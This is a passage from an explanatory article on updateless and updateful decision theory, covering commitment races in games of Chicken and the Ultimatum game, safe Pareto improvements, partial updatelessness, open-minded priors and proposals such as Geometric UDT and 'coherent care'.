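Yudkowsky also objected in the comments to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared to learn things. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning is just reacting to new information as its past self would want it to, so it "should never need to remain ignorant of anything". The only exception would be when it faces a perverse agent that harms itself to punish others for having learned something. On this view, apart from that case, only updateful agents have a reason to avoid information.

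Soto agreed, and said that the scared agent was a caricature for lay readers. The trade-off is whether to let a future action depend on some piece of information, and an updateless agent has to decide this from its prior. No rule gives the right answer for every prior, so agents that start with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. Yudkowsky's point refutes the idea of an agent that refuses to take in information, but the drivers at 90% and 95% could still crash even if they watched each other the whole way.

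They also disagree about whether intelligence will close the gap. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto compares coordinating to playing the board game Go. As a machine gets better at Go, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Likewise, smarter agents would find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

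Soto is unsure which kind of agent would last longer. Never yielding is a large bet on the prior. Updateful agents always avoid the crash, so they might outlast agents that make this bet, much as cautious gamblers outlast those who stake everything on favourable odds. But rivals might exploit the updateful agents until they had little left.

According to Nesov, an updateful agent loses out by using its knowledge of what a rival has done to choose its policy. An agent can have that knowledge without harm if it chooses its policy without using it, and then applies the policy to what it knows. All its possible selves then follow the same policy, including the one that sees the rival throw out the wheel, the one that doesn't, and the one that exists only in the rival's prediction. The rival can inspect this policy before deciding whether to commit.

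An updateful agent that sees its rival throw the steering wheel out of the window decides afresh for that situation alone, so its action no longer follows the policy that coordinates its possible selves. Nesov distinguishes this from a case in which an agent follows a shared policy, but in a way too complicated for its rival to trace. Making the agent more transparent would fix the second problem but not the first, since a rival who can see exactly how an updateful agent thinks will see that it is going to swerve.

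### Resisting just enough

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, uses the Ultimatum game. Two people have $10 to divide, and they get nothing if they can't agree. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the other person insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets just under $5 on average, and would have done at least as well by asking for $5. An updateful agent that believes the other person won't accept less than $6 takes the remaining $4 every time.

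A commenter under Soto's post suggested applying the idea to Chicken by going straight at a committed driver just often enough to make them regret committing. With the payoffs above, if you go straight with probability r, the committed driver's expected payoff is 1 − 11r. If r is above 1/11, or about 9%, this is less than the 0 they would get if you both swerved. Going straight at that rate lowers your own expected payoff against a committed driver from −1 to about −1.82. An updateful agent won't do this, because once the other driver's wheel is gone, it can still get −1 by swerving.

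An updateless agent weighs that loss against the bullying it prevents. If it also swerves whenever the other driver hasn't committed, opportunists gain nothing by committing, so they swerve too and both drivers get 0. The updateless agent still loses an average of 1.82 to diehards.

| Policy on seeing a commitment | Average payoff under the prior | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | −1 | below 45% |
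| Go straight about one time in eleven | about −1.82(1 − p) | between 45% and 89% |
| Never yield, and never swerve for anyone | p − 10(1 − p) | above 89% |

You therefore need some confidence that your rivals are opportunists to justify resisting occasionally, but much less than you need to justify never yielding. If most of them are diehards, resisting only causes more crashes.

Soto objected that a rival can use the same method against you by checking what you consider fair and punishing you according to how far that is from its own view, which would give you a reason to adopt its view. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to reason one level above them. But another commenter pointed out that several splits can look fair in lopsided games, and that agents in a commitment race choose their policies before they know each other's. Dai, who had thought about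 the problem on and off since 2009, did not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1984. You share a desert island with someone who always carries out threats, and who has enslaved you by threatening to set off a bomb that would destroy you both. You end your slavery by visibly turning yourself into someone who always ignores threats. One day your captor forgets that you have changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless you hand over a coconut. You refuse, and you both die. Parfit held that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but still irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. An updateful agent would agree with both judgements, while an updateless agent rejects the second if refusing was part of the best policy under its prior.

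### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 a writer on LessWrong argued that the time pressure is mostly imaginary. The main deadline is the moment you look at your rival's commitment, so you can think for as long as you like and commit to roughly a fair share before looking. Graded penalties then limit the loss from small mistakes. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each cuts the other back to 49%, then removes another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

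Some rivals make themselves immovable before bargaining starts. A commenter argued that refusing their demands punishes the earlier decision to do so. If most immovable rivals began as agents seeking an unfair advantage, others will learn to refuse them all. The writer then found a possible flaw in the original argument. You seem to do better by making an exception for a rival who committed without foreseeing that you would make one. Resisting such a rival gains you nothing, because your resistance played no part in its decision. But if agents commonly make this exception, committing blindly becomes advantageous again. The commenter's punishment works only if would-be bullies can anticipate the refusals, and the exception is based on the assumption that they can't.

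DiGiovanni raises a similar problem in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between AIs. A commenter had said that suitable threat-resistant policies would solve the problem. DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that threatening someone is irrational if you *know* they have such a policy. Your rival may have committed earlier, when it expected you to have a different policy. In the agenda's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

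The agenda therefore aims to make such collisions less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, an agent might adopt a "surrogate goal", something it didn't previously care about, and give in to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against what it really values. Its rival can then threaten the surrogate goal without losing bargaining power, and carrying out the threat does less real damage.

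*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies the approach to a version of Chicken. The players first agree to play a symbolic "token" game and let its result determine their real actions. If both choose "straight" in the token game, a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve. Making a crash less likely would, by itself, make going straight more tempting, so the agreement must also improve the other outcomes to keep the incentives the same as in ordinary Chicken. Both players then benefit regardless of what they believe about each other, even if their priors differ.

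However, the agenda warns that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Similarly, the token game can't help a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel. The agenda also warns that agents may demand more once they expect conflict to be less harmful, just as people may take more risks once they have insurance.

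## Why the line between updateful and updateless is hard to draw

An agent can update on some information but not all of it. It might ignore how Omega's coin landed when it decides whether to pay, yet take full account of a rival throwing out a steering wheel. Soto (2024) notes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that there are infinitely many such partly updateless designs between fully updateful and fully updateless agents, and that they don't all lie on a single scale.

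### More and less updateful

Soto formalizes this idea by treating a commitment as a set of facts that the agent won't update on. An agent that commits to the empty set is completely updateful, and one that commits to the set of all facts is completely updateless. One commitment is more updateful than another if it contains only some of the facts in the other.

In an example with just two facts, p is how Omega's coin landed and q is how a second, unconnected Omega's coin landed. Both coins land tails, and each Omega asks for $100.

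| The agent won't update on | First Omega | Second Omega |
|---|---|---|
| neither fact | refuses | refuses |
| p | pays | refuses |
| q | refuses | pays |
| p or q | pays | pays |

The agent in the top row is the most updateful of the four, and the agent in the bottom row is the least. The two in the middle can't be ranked against each other, because each updates on something the other ignores. With ten facts there are 1,024 possible commitments, and at most 11 of them can be placed in a single order from least to most updateful. So it's often impossible to say which of two agents is more updateful.

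An agent's commitments about which facts to update on can be complicated. One commenter suggested committing to ignore a fact with some probability, or updating only on learning that at least three out of five statements are true. A real agent also can't list in advance everything it might learn, so it has to commit to a program that sorts facts as they arrive. It may not know how the program will treat most of them, and working this out could teach it something it would have preferred to ignore.

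Soto counts an agent as updating on a fact if some of its actions would have differed had the fact been different. By that standard, a completely updateless agent in the room with the red and blue lights presses the same button whatever it sees. A UDT agent presses the button that matches the light, so it is not "completely updateless" in Soto's sense. Soto accepts that UDT can choose a strategy that behaves updatefully if its prior favours one, but it can't later change its mind about which such strategy is best.

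### Calculations and observations

A commenter under Soto's post proposed a natural place to draw the line, where an agent should update on what it works out by thinking but not on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which would remove much of the pressure in commitment races. It still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging.

It does badly in logical counterfactual mugging, where Omega uses something like the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. Once the agent has calculated the digit and found that it lost, it refuses to pay. The commenter expected such cases to be rare enough to accept, and thought that an agent that anticipated one could find some way to commit itself in advance.

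Soto replied that no sharp line separates calculation from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths of logic and meaning can be cleanly separated from truths of experience. The commenter answered that you can define the agent's input channel and call whatever comes through it an observation. That draws a definite line, but its position depends on where the agent ends and the world begins. For example, a digit counts as a calculation if the agent works it out itself, but as an observation if the agent reads it off a pocket calculator.

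Soto's other objections concern rivals. Muggings over digits of π may be rare, but bargaining can have the same structure, because you may learn what a rival has committed to by thinking about it. An agent that updates on its own calculations would therefore be safe only if others did the same, and agents with different priors might not agree to that. Binding yourself beforehand isn't reliable either, since you would have to do it before thinking much about the problem. The commenter asked for a realistic case where ignoring your own calculations helps in bargaining, but Soto was short of time and didn't give one. The commenter was content to lose some value for a simpler theory.

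*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises the more basic problem that it's unclear what it would mean not to update on a mathematical fact. When Omega uses a coin, it only has to imagine the coin landing the other way, but a digit of π requires it to imagine an impossible world. A capable agent can calculate the digit in many ways, so to fool it consistently, Omega would have to change the result of every method, then everything connected with those results, and so on through all of mathematics.

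Suppose Omega changes only the most obvious calculations. The digit is really 1, and Omega rewards agents that would have paid if it had been 0. One agent uses an obscure method that Omega overlooks. Even in Omega's imagined world, this agent concludes that the digit is 1, so it adopts a policy of paying on 0, which it expects to cost nothing. The real agent then gets the reward. Another agent uses a standard method. In the imagined world, it concludes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing. The post calls the problem unfair because the two agents differ only in how they did the calculation.

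The post goes on to suggest a different dividing line, based on what the predictor holds fixed. Suppose Omega pays $2 on heads to agents that would hand over $1 on tails, and you can look at a clue first. The clue is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it is right 75% of the time. Paying whatever the clue shows is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

while paying only if the clue favours heads is worth

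0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

An updateless agent should therefore update on the clue, but only if Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the coin landing tails. If Omega instead imagines a clue that favours tails, an agent that pays only on a heads clue never wins the $2 and would do better to ignore the clue.

By this rule, an agent should update on anything that stays the same in the predictor's "what if", whether the agent calculated it or observed it. The post's proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover mathematical facts. To apply the rule, the agent also has to know something about the predictor, and a fact that is safe to update on with one predictor may not be safe with another.

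### An updateless agent still has to learn

In the usual version of counterfactual mugging, the agent has a prior in which the coin is fair and Omega is honest. Demski asks how the agent came to have such a convenient prior. A real agent would have had to learn about coins, dollars and Omega before it could describe the problem. It has already updated on all of that, so it is updateless only about what it observes afterwards.

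In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK use a game of Chicken to consider agents whose priors leave out some possibilities. Suppose an updateless driver has never thought of diehards, who commit to not yielding no matter what they predict. Its prior contains only opportunists, so it plans never to yield. Then it sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel, and the possibility of diehards occurs to it. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it only shifts probability among possibilities the agent has already considered.

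A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan and risks a crash. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known about diehards, and then follows the best policy by that prior. If it must choose between always and never yielding, then with the payoffs used earlier, it yields when the new prior gives diehards a probability above 18%, the same threshold as before. An agent that splits its belief evenly between the two types therefore yields.

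An opportunist who foresees this can throw out the steering wheel to make the agent think of diehards. One commenter objected that being able to revoke a commitment gives away bargaining power. Kokotajlo worried that the race would start again, with agents doing unexpected things to add new possibilities to each other's priors.

Macé and his co-authors reply that an agent that had known about diehards from the start would have yielded too, so the opportunist can gain only what it could have gained from a better-informed agent. They also describe a version of the agent that returns to its old plan whenever revising that plan would make it exploitable. This version deters opportunists but crashes into every real diehard. They show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

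Open-minded agents seem to be updateless about evidence and updateful about new ideas. Soto points out that the more broadly "new idea" is defined, the more updating these agents do. Kokotajlo was not convinced that learning evidence and learning new ideas are different enough to support this distinction.

A prior can also contain too much. Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward agents for it. An updateless agent on Earth still has to count what its policy would earn there. If its prior gives Lizard World probability λ, and the lizards pay R to agents that would refuse Omega on Earth, it compares

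- paying, worth (1 − λ) × $4,950
- refusing, worth λ × R

At λ = 50%, a UDT agent refuses to pay if the lizards offer more than $4,950. At λ = 1%, it refuses only if they offer more than $490,050. Its prior may therefore lead it to act like an updateful agent and refuse to pay.

This is the same problem as No-mega, but here it threatens learning in general. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior may include worlds with lizards, and a UDT agent can't dismiss those worlds after learning that it lives on Earth. One commenter replied that other creatures might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but still thought that a UDT agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own.

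A related case comes from the discussion under Demski's essay. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should make rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which. Making the right thing scores 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. Making the wrong thing scores 0. Following the evidence averages 95 and always making rainbows averages 50, so a UDT agent follows the evidence.

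Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would make if the other one were true also matters. If rainbows matter, a policy of always making them scores 100 in each of the two possible worlds, or 200 in total. That hypothesis has a probability of one half, so the policy scores 100 on average. Following the evidence still scores 95, so the UDT agent makes rainbows whatever it learns. The condition for updateful and updateless agents to agree was that the value of a policy splits into separate pieces for each observation, and that condition no longer holds.

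Demski has considered a compromise called *eventual learning*, in which the agent uses UDT but gradually updates its prior on past observations. At any moment it is updateless about recent facts and updateful about older ones. Suppose Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 over the *same* coin toss. A UDT agent that started with a 50–50 prior pays forever, while an eventual learner pays for a while and then stops. This captures some of the gains of both approaches, but someone still has to decide how quickly the prior should update. A critic pointed out that the agent acts on too little information if its prior updates too slowly, and loses the benefit of not updating if it updates too fast.

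Another compromise treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500, and Omega will come five times about one coin. You choose the number of payments, n, that maximises the product of your final wealth on tails and on heads:

(500 − 100n) × (500 + 10,000n)

The best choice is to pay twice, which leaves you with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. This assumes that each side would get nothing if they failed to agree. Demski's *Geometric UDT*, which turns the idea into an explicit proposal, makes the updateful policy the fallback instead. If heads and tails were the only parties, the tails side would then refuse to pay, because it could keep its $500 and the heads side has nothing to offer in return. The tails side would agree to pay only as part of a larger bargain.

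### Beliefs or values

An agent that refuses to pay Omega may think that the heads world doesn't exist. Alternatively, it may keep its prior and not care what happens in that world. Fallenstein worked out when these two attitudes lead to the same choices. Let m(w, π) be 1 if the agent makes its observation in world w under policy π, and 0 otherwise. Updating then ranks policies by

Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) · m(w, π)

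The second sum is the prior probability of making the observation. If it is the same for every policy, dividing by it doesn't change their ranking. The agent then ranks policies by prior expected value, with zero weight on every world in which it doesn't make the observation. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for money on tails whatever your policy is, so the two attitudes are equivalent. In Transparent Newcomb, your policy affects your chance of seeing a full box, so the two attitudes can rank policies differently.

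If updating amounts to giving other worlds zero weight, an agent could also give them some weight. The 2014 comment containing the word "updateful" asked about this middle position. Such an agent might give the tails world a weight of 1 and the heads world a weight between 0 and 1. In the standard mugging, it pays if the weight on heads times $10,000 is more than $100, which means any weight above 0.01. If Omega offers only $101 in return for the $100, the weight has to be above 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that gives heads a weight of 0.5 looks updateless in the first case and updateful in the second.

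The comment also suggests splitting the agent's values, so that its concern for others stays updateless while its concern for itself changes with what it observes. Whether the agent pays could then depend on who would receive the $10,000.

Fallenstein rejects the zero-weight reading as a defence of updating because that reading gives the same bad answer in the case of the button that makes you suffer but doesn't affect humanity's fate. The prior probability that Omega hands you the button is one half whether or not you would press it, so the equivalence holds and the agent still presses it.

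The reading also makes an agent's choices depend on where zero is set, though adding the same amount to every outcome shouldn't change what the agent prefers. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button, and you value the resulting world at −5. A world without you counts as zero, so you don't press. If you add 10 to every outcome, the world with you in it is worth 5 but the world without you still counts as zero, so you press, although your preferences haven't changed. This objection doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, where your policy doesn't affect the chance of being asked and the added amount therefore benefits every policy equally.

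Demski's 2026 essay *coherent care* offers a more general way to combine beliefs and values. An agent's decisions could be united by concern for the same thing, even if its beliefs about that thing change. For example, an agent might care about what happens in the real world but be unsure which world that is. How Omega's coin landed would then be part of its *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what matters. If it learned that the coin landed tails, it would also learn that the money it could have received on heads doesn't matter, and it could refuse to pay without working against itself.

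Demski sketches a spectrum with updateful and updateless agents at the two extremes. A fully updateful agent treats every fact as a moral fact, so anything it learns can change what it cares about. A fully updateless agent is already certain what matters, so no observation changes how much it cares about each possible world. Most agents could fall somewhere in between. Demski calls the idea speculative and hasn't worked out the details.

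The same essay proposes two conditions for judging whether a decision problem gives an agent accurate beliefs. *Observation calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to match the true probabilities given its observation. This still allows Omega to ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box when the real box is empty. *Subjective-state calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to match how often they are true across all the occasions on which it holds them, including those Omega only imagines. An agent that is certain the box is full fails, because Omega sometimes imagines it seeing a full box when the real one is empty. To pass, the agent must allow that it may exist only in Omega's imagination.

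The possibility of being a simulation can make an updateful agent pay. Suppose that on heads, Omega makes its prediction by running a perfect simulation of you being asked for $100. When you are asked, you can't tell whether you are the real person on tails or the simulation on heads. If you give each a probability of one half and care about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as for the updateless agent, even though you have updated on everything you know.

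Demski thinks that observation calibration favours UDT and subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories. Observation calibration seems to be more general. Almost any problem that meets the subjective-state condition can be rewritten to meet the observation condition, by treating each change of belief as ordinary updating within a larger set of possibilities. The exception is when the agent comes to consider something possible that it had given zero probability, as when a driver first thinks of diehards. Demski sees no obvious way to translate in the other direction without limiting what predictors can do, but is open to the two conditions being equally expressive.
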